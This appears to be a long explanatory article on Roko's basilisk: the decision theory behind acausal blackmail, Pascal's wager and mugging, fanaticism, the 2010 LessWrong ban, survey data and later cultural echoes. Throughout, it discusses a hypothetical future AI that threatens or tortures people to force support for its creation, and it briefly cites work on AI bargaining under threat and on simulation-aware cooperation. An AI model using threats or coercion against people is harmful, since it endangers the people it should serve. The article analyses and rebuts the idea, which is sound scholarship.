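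Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein have since defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends causal decision theory. It starts with a problem about a lesion that makes people want to smoke and changes it step by step into Newcomb's problem. Almost everyone agrees that it's fine to smoke in the first problem, so those who take one box in the last have to say where their answer changes. The paper also describes a realistic version of Newcomb's problem and argues that functional decision theorists would do no better in it than causal ones, so they can't use the familiar taunt that people who take both boxes don't get rich.

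### Commitment races

Even if the right policy for a single person is to refuse, two sides that are both trying to set policies can both end up worse off. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and take no account of who behaved badly first. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. For example, when two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, the first to throw away his steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

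People have a head start of years or decades over an AI that doesn't exist yet, and anyone can decide today never to give in to its threats. But committing first may not deter the AI. If it follows an updateless decision theory, it might act on the commitment it would have chosen before it knew anything about people's determination to refuse. If it then punished people who had been determined to refuse from the start, both sides would lose.

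Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents can avoid this by making unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to share, and one demands $6 and will otherwise leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree slightly less than five times out of six. The person demanding $6 would then get a little under $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for half. The drawback is that sometimes both get nothing. If the fair payment to a blackmailer is zero, the same approach means never paying. Kokotajlo is less confident that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory.

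Other researchers have looked for ways to make threats less harmful when they occur. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops an idea that Baumann proposed in 2017. Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's records, which a criminal might threaten to delete. The hospital could make the agent care just as much about a file of random numbers. The criminal can then threaten to delete that file instead and will get paid as often as before, but if the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, no patient suffers. This is a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the bargaining that leaves neither side worse off.

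A surrogate goal has two advantages over a vow never to give in. It doesn't make the threatener worse off, so he has no reason to resist it, and nobody has to work out beforehand which side is in the stronger position. But a surrogate goal doesn't help if the criminal ignores the decoy and threatens the real records. It also wouldn't help Roko's donors much, since people can't decide to dread losing some random numbers as much as they dread torture.

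### Whether a copy would be you

An AI that arrived within a few decades could directly punish many of the people who did not donate. If it arrived after their deaths, it would have to make copies of them, as in the popular version of the story. That threat could frighten you only if the AI would have enough information to reconstruct your mind, perhaps from old emails and photographs. The copy would also have to be conscious, and you would have to care about its fate as you care about your own future.

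Decision theory doesn't give you a reason to care what happens to a copy of yourself. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that you have a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, they mean only that the predictor's model of you gives the same answers as you. They allow that the model might consist of notes on scratch paper, which nobody thinks have feelings. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoner and her clone care only about their own sentences. If each regarded the other's years in prison as her own, they would have no dilemma.

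People who believe that you are a particular living body will say that the copy is someone else. Torturing it would be a dreadful crime, but you would not be the victim. People who believe that you consist of your memories and character may say that the copy is you. They then have to explain what happens if the AI makes a thousand copies, since these can't all be the same person. Someone who thought the copies were strangers might still give money to protect them, as she might help pay a ransom for a stranger's child, but then the threat would work because she is kind.

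MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two machines are doing different calculations if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but the same calculation if it means "positive" abroad. He thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct. If he is right, it's hard to see how a process in a computer could count as you just because it runs the same algorithm as your brain.

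Armstrong's story about the boxed AI and its guard suggests a more direct threat, that you may already be a simulated copy. A copy who refuses to help might be tormented a minute later, and she could fear that without accepting any special theory. But a simulated donation doesn't pay for real computers. The AI gains from the copy's decision only if the original person makes the same decision for the same reasons, and the original decided long ago, knowing almost nothing about the AI.

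*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an AI that believed it was in a simulation would have an incentive to cooperate with whoever was running the simulation, because they could shut it down. An AI about to torture people who hadn't donated might therefore have to consider whether someone had built its world to test whether it would do so.

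## Whether a tiny chance of punishment is a reason to pay

The objections to acausal blackmail don't rule out a future AI that punishes people who failed to help it. Someone who accepts them all might still put the chance of punishment at one in a thousand or one in a billion. According to step 5 of the basilisk claim, she should help the AI anyway, because the punishment would be so terrible. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made a similar argument about God in the seventeenth century, and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with it.

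### Pascal's wager

In the *Pensées*, his notes for an unfinished book, Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, since he thought reason couldn't settle whether God exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, he was one of the first people to use what decision theorists now call expected utility. To calculate it for an option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total. For example, a coin toss that pays you $10 for heads and costs you $1 for tails is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1, or $4.50 on average, so you should accept it.

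Pascal took the reward for believers to be infinite, and everything else at stake to be finite.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| Wager against God | Finite | Finite | Finite |

Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that God exists should wager on God, just like someone who thinks the chance is 50%.

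However, the infinite reward makes wagering for God no better than many other choices. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite reward is still infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. Going out for a hamburger is just as good if there is some chance that you will end up a believer afterwards.

*Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, describes a version that avoids this problem. Pascal was addressing a finite number of real people, so one of them must give God the lowest probability above zero. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person would also persuade everyone else.

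### The sum for the basilisk

Pascal's God offers a reward, while the AI in the basilisk story only offers to leave people alone, but the calculation is similar. Let *c* be the cost of paying, *H* the harm of the punishment, and *p* the chance of punishment that paying would avert. A person should pay if

*pH* > *c*

Suppose that paying is as bad for her as losing 100 happy days, and the punishment is as bad as losing a million. If *p* is one in 1,000, paying saves her 1,000 happy days on average and loses her 100. She should pay as long as *p* is above one in 10,000.

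*p* is the chance that she is punished if she refuses, minus the chance that she is punished if she pays. People can easily confuse it with the larger chance that a punishing AI will exist. Suppose she accepts the 1% chance of such an AI that Roko asked his readers to consider. Paying would make a difference only if the AI had a record of what she did and thought her gift large enough. If the chance of the first is one in two and the chance of the second is one in five, *p* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. Any doubt about whether the AI would carry out its threat lowers *p* further.

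Under Roko's donor clause, which demands everything a donor can spare, *p* is zero for anyone who gives less.

Some retellings make the punishment eternal, which makes expected harm useless for deciding whether to pay. If *H* is infinite and paying cuts the chance of punishment from 2% to 1%, the expected harm is infinite whether she pays or not. For Pascal's case, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed comparing the probabilities when the expectations are infinite. By that rule, she should pay, but she should also give up everything she owns to reduce the chance by one in a trillion.

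### Rival gods and rival AIs

In 1746 Denis Diderot objected to Pascal's wager that an imam could reason the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later made the same point about Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If several gods each reward only their own followers, the wager gives you no reason to choose one over another. There might even be a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits this possibility to the philosopher Michael Martin, who called such a god a "perverse master".

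The same objection applies to AIs. One might punish people who helped a competitor, or people who gave in to threats and so made threats profitable. Let *q* be the chance that paying would bring on a punishment the person would otherwise have escaped. If both punishments are equally bad, she should pay only if

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*

With the figures used above, *p* is 0.001, *H* is a million happy days and *c* is 100.

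| *q* | Average gain from paying, before the cost | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 days | Pay |
| 0.0008 | 200 days | Pay |
| 0.00095 | 50 days | Keep the money |
| 0.0012 | −200 days | Refuse, even if paying were free |

Nobody knows which row we are in, or even whether *p* − *q* is positive. A worse punishment doesn't help, because it makes the answer depend more on small differences that nobody can estimate. If *H* is a trillion happy days, *p* only has to exceed *q* by one in 10 billion for paying to be worthwhile, but an error of one in a billion in either figure changes the result by 1,000 days, ten times what you lose by paying.

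Not knowing *p* and *q* isn't a reason to treat them as equal, which would make paying a waste of money. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning isn't one half. It may be more honest to use ranges. If all she can say is that *p* and *q* both lie between 0.0001 and 0.002, paying could gain or lose her up to 1,900 days, so the calculation doesn't determine whether she should pay. Hájek similarly argues that Pascal's wager fails if a person's probability for God is a range that includes zero.

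Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more likely than others. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them, and William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than his rivals. Paul Saka answers that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Islam, Judaism, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, so considering only gods with a tradition still leaves many rivals. Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the ambitious form of the objection fails, then revives it.

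A believer in the basilisk can't use tradition to choose between AIs that nobody has built, but has a better reason to think the basilisk more likely than an AI that punishes its helpers. Almost any AI with a goal would prefer to have existed sooner, and punishing its own helpers would discourage people from building it. If that makes *p* ten times *q*, the objection reduces the value of paying by only a tenth.

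This deals with the perverse master but not with competing AIs. Suppose two AI projects, A and B, each have a 40% chance of producing the ruler of the world. Whichever AI wins will spare its own helpers, but it has a 1% chance of punishing people who helped neither project and a 2% chance of punishing people who helped its rival.

| Choice | Risk if A wins | Risk if B wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
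| Help nobody | 0.4 × 1% | 0.4 × 1% | 0.8% |
| Help A | 0 | 0.4 × 2% | 0.8% |

Helping A makes her no safer than helping neither AI, even though both wanted to be built. To gain anything, she would have to pick the one that wins, in an industry where the leader often changes.

Jordan's "ecumenical" reply on Pascal's behalf is that it may still be better to choose some god and hope than to choose none. The corresponding advice would be to support some AI project. In this example, following that advice gains her nothing, and it would make matters worse if the winning AI punished its rival's supporters more harshly than people who supported neither.

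### Pascal's mugging

Three years before Roko's post, Yudkowsky worried about a version of the wager with finite stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets the money.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The mugger's number is far larger still, but takes only six characters to write.

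This matters because a common way of assigning probabilities treats simpler hypotheses as more likely. In its mathematical form, Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagined a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible. Multiplying the mugger's number by that probability would still leave a vast number.

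Finite stakes make the problem worse in one way. If every god offers an infinite reward, you can argue that the rewards cancel out, but finite amounts cancel only if they are exactly equal. An AI that calculated precisely would find some tiny difference between the chance that paying saves those people and the chance that paying kills them, and that difference would outweigh every other consideration, including the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

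In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal gives up his wallet.

Hájek and Jackson add that, by the same reasoning, you shouldn't wait for a mugger to ask, because there is also a tiny chance that a random passer-by would reward you enormously for your wallet. They cite Hiller and Hansen's reply that for every mugger there could be another who would reward you just as well for refusing.

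Some of the first people to comment on Yudkowsky's post also thought the possibilities cancelled out. Another commenter replied that the mugger has told you what he will do, and people tell the truth more often than chance. This is weak evidence, since a mugger has an obvious motive to lie, but there isn't even weak evidence of this kind for the basilisk, because no AI has told anyone what it wants. Roko was guessing, and later storytellers made different guesses.

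A person who believes that paying would avert a 1% chance of torture isn't being mugged in Yudkowsky's sense. If her figure were right, she would have an ordinary reason to pay, like someone who buys insurance, so her critics have to dispute the figure. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging*, people misuse the term by applying it to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. That criticism may apply when somebody uses the term for AI risk in general.

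### Three ways to keep your wallet

Kenneth Arrow and many other economists have held that utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing that could happen to you is more than a billion times as bad as paying, you can ignore any threat for which *p* is below one in a billion.

A limit on how bad an outcome can count as being is plausible for what happens to one person, but less so for disasters that affect many. Suppose that *n* deaths count as 1,000,000*n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000,000), so that no disaster counts for more than a million. A billion deaths then count as about 999,001 and two billion as about 999,500. The second billion adds only 499, about as much as the first 500 deaths in a disaster. Someone who used this scale would be about as keen to save 500 people from a shipwreck as to save a billion from a war that was going to kill two billion.

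Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed this, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions. But it is hard to choose a cutoff. If you ignore every risk below one in a million, you would ignore the risk from each of 10,000 machines that has a one in 2 million chance of killing somebody, even though the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is about one in 200.

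Something besides low probability also seems to make the mugger's offer absurd. Hájek and Jackson describe a case from Kaczmarek in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is tiny, but handing over the wallet seems much more sensible than paying the mugger. Some philosophers therefore suggest ignoring only far-fetched possibilities, but they have had trouble saying what makes a possibility far-fetched. Kosonen argues that someone who ignores small probabilities can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money.

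The remaining approach is to believe people less the more they promise. In Bostrom's story, Pascal settles on one chance in 10 quadrillion before he hears the final offer and doesn't change his mind afterwards. But a liar can easily add zeros to a promise, so Pascal could have lowered his probability at least as fast as the promise grew. If he never gives a promise of *n* happy days more than one chance in *n*, his expected gain is never more than one day, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer.

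Hanson suggested as a justification that a random person is very unlikely to be able to affect an enormous number of others. Yudkowsky objected that applying this strictly would force us to reject even overwhelming evidence that we had such influence. He had also considered giving a lower probability to hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but that would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop needs less computation than a universe.

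These are serious problems for a general theory of belief, but we need only a modest version of the rule to answer the basilisk. The people who made Roko's punishment longer and crueller had no new evidence about AI. If somebody retells the story with a punishment a million times worse, we have no reason to keep *p* the same.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed finite good and any probability above zero, it would be better to have that probability of getting some larger finite good.

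In Wilkinson's main example, you have $2,000 to give to charity. You can buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has some minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is "surely not", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

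One of his arguments proceeds in small steps. Suppose you could either save one life for certain or have a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand. The second option seems better. Reducing that chance by 0.1% of its value to save a million instead seems better still. After about 13,800 such steps, you have a one in a million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. If each step was an improvement, this last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

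To avoid this conclusion, we must either reject one of the steps, even though each involves accepting only a slightly lower chance of a much greater good, or say that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas similarly argue that we must accept fanaticism, be implausibly averse to risk, or have preferences that form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

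Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let remote events affect their choices. On the capped scale for deaths, for example, how much the next 500 deaths matter depends on how many people have already died, so a donor might have to find out how many people died in ancient Egypt before she could choose between two charities today.

He puts little trust in the intuition against fanaticism because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition but don't show that it is wrong. Someone who is bad at telling a hundredth from a millionth can still be right to refuse a gamble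 with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning.

The debate is unresolved. Jeffrey Russell calls the situation "unstable", because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the argument about remote events against objections from Russell and Goodsell. Hájek and Jackson think that rejecting fanaticism may be worse than accepting it.

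But even a fanatic doesn't have to pay the basilisk. Fanaticism is the view that a big enough prize can make up for any fixed probability. It doesn't imply that the probability stays fixed as the prize grows, or that *p* is greater than *q*. A fanatic also has to compare paying with every other use of the money. If the same donation had a slightly better chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill billions, *c* would include all those lives, and the threat to one donor would be small by comparison.

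### What Pascal's table leaves out

The basilisk is easier to satisfy than God in one respect. People can't just decide to believe something, and William James suspected that God might not reward those who believed for personal gain. An AI that wanted money would presumably not care why people paid.

But Pascal's table assumes that your choice doesn't affect whether God exists or the terms he sets for rewarding people. The basilisk doesn't fit this assumption, because its threat supposedly applies only to people who have heard of it, and whether the AI has any reason to make the threat depends on how they would respond.

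If Pascal is right, a missionary does people a favour by telling them about the wager, but if Roko is right, telling people about the AI puts them in danger, because those who haven't heard of it are safe. Suppose someone explains the basilisk to 1,000 people and 100 of them pay. She has cost those 100 their money and exposed the other 900 to a risk they didn't have before.

A person's policy can also change the risk. Suppose the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of punishing someone who would have given in to a real threat but didn't pay, and a one in 100,000 chance of punishing someone who would never give in. With *H* at a million happy days, the first person faces an expected loss of 1,000 days, and paying to avoid it means giving up 100. The second faces an expected loss of only 10. Being someone who never pays is therefore better than paying, even though the first person should pay by the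 simple test. This holds only if the AI can tell the two kinds of people apart and treats them differently.

Finally, in the popular version of the story, paying helps to create the AI, whereas praying doesn't bring God into existence. If a donation raises the probability of the punishing AI by one in 100 billion, and this AI would torture 100 million people, the expected harm to them is 100 million × 1,000,000 ÷ 100 billion, or 1,000 happy days. That is as much as the donor saves for herself when *p* is one in 1,000, but the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

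## How a deleted post became famous, and what people did with it

The basilisk could supposedly harm only people who had heard of it, so in July 2010 Yudkowsky tried to stop it spreading by deleting Roko's post and banning the subject from LessWrong. The ban lasted about five years, and by the end of it the basilisk was one of the best-known things about the site.

### The reply and the ban

Yudkowsky answered Roko in the comments on 24 July, the day after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and put several sentences in capital letters. His reasons for removing the post were that it might give people "horrible nightmares" and that it might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their blackmail against anyone who had thought about them in enough detail.

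He ended with a note for readers who wondered why such an odd idea had made him so angry. He wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Elsewhere in the comment he doubted that anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger, but the note was much easier to follow than the rest, and it read as if he believed in the threat.

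Moderators kept removing mentions of the subject. According to RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, one user threatened to retaliate for every censored post by emailing bloggers who might help bring about harmful regulation, and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. This was ordinary blackmail, since the user existed and everyone could read the demand, and Yudkowsky did not give in.

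### From RationalWiki to Slate

RationalWiki is a volunteer-written site that criticizes pseudoscience and other ideas its editors think are cranky. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about the affair to the site's article on LessWrong. It described an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this belief from what Yudkowsky wrote, without any survey or interviews.

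The paragraph eventually became its own article. Because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main public source for several years. Its editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was criticizing them.

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger traced how this mistake spread. RationalWiki called the basilisk "an argument used" to get people to accept certain ideas about AI or even donate money, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other websites then repeated the claim. Bensinger called this "citogenesis", the webcomic xkcd's word for how an unsupported statement on a wiki can become accepted as fact after a publication copies it.

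The story reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that people committed to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory made the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, and that at least some members of LessWrong accepted all the argument's premises. He didn't claim that the AI was likely to exist. He also quoted a friend who suggested that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". His case against people on LessWrong depended on how many of them believed in the basilisk, but he did not say how many did.

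Yudkowsky replied on Reddit in August. In November xkcd ran a cartoon about an AI that prefers to stay in its box. In the caption, the artist says he is working on an AI that will torment everyone who didn't make fun of the people worried about the basilisk.

In October 2015, Bensinger announced in a post to LessWrong's users that the ban was over and that they could send people to a new page explaining the argument. Moderators could still remove especially poor discussions. His main correction was that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument. They didn't think it was a good reason to either oppose or support work on AI safety.

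He also thought that reporters had confused two accusations. One was using a bad argument to extort money from people, which is serious misconduct, and the other was only owning a blog where somebody once posted a bad argument.

### Why the ban backfired

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house in a collection about coastal erosion. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Over the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the website that hosted it. People now call it the "Streisand effect" when an attempt to hide something makes it famous.

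The basilisk was especially likely to spread this way because people take a warning not to read something as a dare, and they enjoy passing dares on to their friends. Outsiders would have had little reason to look at Roko's post if it had stayed up among the site's other long posts about decision theory.

The ban also kept the best-informed people out of the conversation. LessWrong had removed the original discussion, including the comments that rejected Roko's argument, and users couldn't start a new one. A journalist in 2013 who wanted to know whether those users were really afraid of a future AI would have found RationalWiki's account and perhaps some screenshots of Yudkowsky shouting in capital letters. An article based on these would then have become a source for the next journalist.

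Finally, outsiders treated the ban as evidence that the forum believed the argument, since people don't usually suppress an idea they consider silly. This is a reasonable guess about the person who imposed the ban, though even he might only have thought the danger possible. But the ban is poor evidence of what the forum's users believed, because they had no say in the decision and several of them objected to it.

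In the discussion under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one reader suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted the publicity, since a clever man would surely have known about the Streisand effect. Bensinger replied that successful secret plots are rare and that angry people in a hurry often make bad decisions. Another reader pointed out that the site had no advertising and that the attention was almost entirely unflattering.

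Another commenter raised a better objection to drawing lessons from the affair, arguing that we only hear about censorship when it fails. According to the commenter, a program on one large Reddit forum removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky might have succeeded if he had removed the post quietly. Instead, he publicly told people who had already seen it that it was too dangerous to read.

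### Whether he had a good reason

An information hazard is true or possibly true information that can do harm by being known, such as instructions for making a deadly virus. This kind of basilisk gets its name from a more fanciful example in David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), in which vandals spray-paint walls with an image that kills people who look at it. They use stencils so that they don't have to see it themselves.

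In 2014, Yudkowsky compared himself to the people in the story who try to clean the walls. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but he worried that it resembled a large family of other arguments, one of which might work if somebody repaired it. He thought that since nobody gained anything from reading such arguments, it didn't matter how unlikely they were to be dangerous. He was also shocked that Roko, who did think the idea might be dangerous, had posted it publicly.

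This reasoning holds only if the post had no benefits and deleting it would reduce the number of people who saw it. Both are doubtful. Roko's defenders thought that AI designers needed to know about the flaw he claimed to have found. And suppose deleting a post protects 2,000 forum readers, but the resulting publicity brings the idea to a million strangers. If each stranger is one five-hundredth as likely to be upset as a forum reader would have been, the deletion causes as much distress as it prevents.

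The basilisk also differs from instructions for making a virus, because discussing a frightening argument can show people what is wrong with it, while discussing the instructions could help someone make the virus. Someone who had read Roko's post before it disappeared and was lying awake over it could no longer ask anyone on LessWrong for help. Even in 2014, Yudkowsky was reluctant to explain why the argument failed, in case a reader found a way round his objections.

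Bensinger argued that the policy was a mistake however dangerous the argument was. If the argument might be repairable, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by publicly scolding its author. If it wasn't, keeping the ban for years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. Bostrom had suggested in a 2011 paper on information hazards that the best response is often to carry on as though there were no hazard.

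Yudkowsky later admitted that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that he had also erred by not saying clearly that he disagreed with him. But he continued to defend the principle that people shouldn't post possible information hazards. His critics can fairly reply that his explanation came four years late, and that his 2010 comment gave readers good reason to think he was worried about the AI as well as about people's feelings.

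### How many people believed it

The best evidence on belief in Roko's basilisk comes from LessWrong's 2016 survey, which also included readers of related blogs. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about the basilisk knew what it was. The next questions were whether they thought the argument was correct and whether they had ever felt anxious about it.

| Question | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | No |
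|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? (about 1,470 answers) | 5% | 23%, who thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons | 72% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? (about 1,610 answers) | 9% | 12%, who said they worry about everything | 79% |

Five percent of the sample is about 75 people, so Auerbach was right that some people accepted the argument, and Bensinger was right that most of the community rejected it. The question was also ambiguous. Someone who answered "yes" might have meant that the AI would punish people, or only that Roko had found a real problem with Yudkowsky's proposed goal for AI.

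The survey was voluntary and took place six years after the post. Readers upset by the subject might have left the site by then, which would make the figures too low. But people with strong feelings about the basilisk may have been more likely to answer questions about it.

Only about a fifth of those who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post, and nearly as many named RationalWiki. So some of the anxious people probably learned about the basilisk because of the publicity that followed a ban meant to protect them.

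### Nightmares and breakdowns

Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares. In Slate's later version, Yudkowsky had supposedly said that Roko gave nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them to the point of breakdown. In 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong stated that Yudkowsky had banned the subject because it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views reproduced Slate's sentence, which it got through the programmer and video maker Carl Brown.

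The numbers grew without any new cases to support them. In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky quoted the sentence about one person and mentioned no breakdowns. In 2021, when a reader asked on LessWrong about Wikipedia's claim, a member passed on a message from the person Roko had apparently meant. The person said they had been anxious about acausal blackmail and living in a simulation, but not about Roko's argument in particular. They said the anxiety had never amounted to a breakdown, that other people would hardly have noticed it, and that it had faded about a decade earlier.

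Roko described the nightmares in the post itself, so the post can't have caused them. They are evidence that the ideas he drew on could upset somebody who thought about them a lot.

Some people were distressed, however. Roko wrote later in 2010 that he wished he had never come across these ideas. RationalWiki's editors have said that worried LessWrong readers wrote to them for help because they couldn't discuss the basilisk on LessWrong, though they haven't said how many. The 9% who reported anxiety in the survey amount to more than 140 people, but the question asked about "any sort of anxiety", which could mean anything from a few uneasy minutes to months of nightmares.

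Participants in the 2021 discussion who had never met anyone seriously upset by the basilisk still thought that mental health problems were more common than usual in their community. They suspected that the community attracted people who already had such problems, for instance because anxious people may be especially interested in how their minds work. If so, a high rate of distress among LessWrong's readers would be weak evidence of the effect of any one idea they read there.

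### The basilisk as religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the affair as an example of "implicit religion", a term for ostensibly secular commitments that work in some ways like religious ones. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she considers what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments and how people on the forum reacted to it. She is especially interested in a tension within the community, whose members aimed to perfect human reasoning and made fun of religion but also talked about a future being with enormous power and its own intentions.

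The story has clear parallels with religion, including a judgement, a hell and a group of people who know what is coming.

These parallels help explain why the popular version of the story is easy to remember and differs from the original. Bensinger thought that people tended to simplify Roko's odd argument into the closest religious theme. An all-powerful judge who demands obedience is a more familiar character than a benevolent machine that punishes charity donors for giving too little.

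But a resemblance to religion doesn't show that a belief is false. Predictions of a climate disaster also involve human wrongdoing and a coming catastrophe, and we judge them by measuring the temperature. Singler's approach helps us understand what people did with Roko's idea, but we have to examine machines to find out whether one could gain power over humanity.

### Songs, television and self-fulfilling stories

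A pun on the basilisk also brought Elon Musk and the Canadian musician Grimes together. In a 2015 music video, Grimes played a character called Rococo Basilisk, a cross between Roko's idea and rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. In 2018 Musk thought of the same pun, discovered that Grimes had already made it, and contacted her. They appeared as a couple at the Met Gala in New York that May, and newspapers around the world explained the thought experiment to their readers.

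Later that year, Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", a song in the style of propaganda for a future AI. Its publicity included the joke that listening to the song would show the AI that you had supported its message. In an episode of the TV comedy *Silicon Valley* from the same year, a programmer decides to help with an AI project so that there will be a record of his support if machines take over. Both jokes rely on the popular version, in which helping is the safe choice.

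"Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*, has a related theme without the threat. A man spends decades looking after the digital creatures in an old computer game. Because he loves them, he gives them more and more computing power and finally helps them gain access to everyone else's minds. This is closer to Butler's idea, in which people build up the machines willingly, than to Roko's.

Admirers of the British philosopher Nick Land sometimes describe the basilisk as a "hyperstition", his word for a fiction that helps to make itself real. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can work this way, because even a sound bank will fail if enough customers hear the rumour and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people came to believe that an AI ruler was inevitable and worked to build one, the story would have helped to produce it.

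In hyperstition, the story influences people and the people build the machine. Every cause comes before its effect, so the objections to Roko's acausal blackmail don't apply. But the resulting AI would be powerful without punishing people, unless somebody designed it to punish them or it learned to do so from the many stories about cruel machines. There is also no good evidence that fear of the basilisk has led anyone to build an AI system. The people who run AI companies have more obvious motives, such as money, curiosity and the hope of curing diseases.

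### The Zizians

Since 2025, news reports about the basilisk have often mentioned a small group called the Zizians, whom authorities have linked to six deaths. Outsiders named the group after Ziz LaSota, a blogger with a degree in computer engineering who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join people working on AI safety and effective charity. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

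LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. She worried that this fear would make her less effective, even if she concluded on reflection that she should disregard it. Her version differs from both Roko's and the popular one. Roko's friendly AI would punish people for doing too little to reduce existential risk, while LaSota's unfriendly AIs would punish her for trying to reduce it.

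The New York Times reported in July 2025 that LaSota had been an avid reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and that she had claimed transgender women were especially suited to AI safety research. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. By then LaSota had been at odds with the centre and with Yudkowsky's institute for years. In 2019 she and three others protested outside one of the centre's events, accusing both organizations of serious ethical failings.

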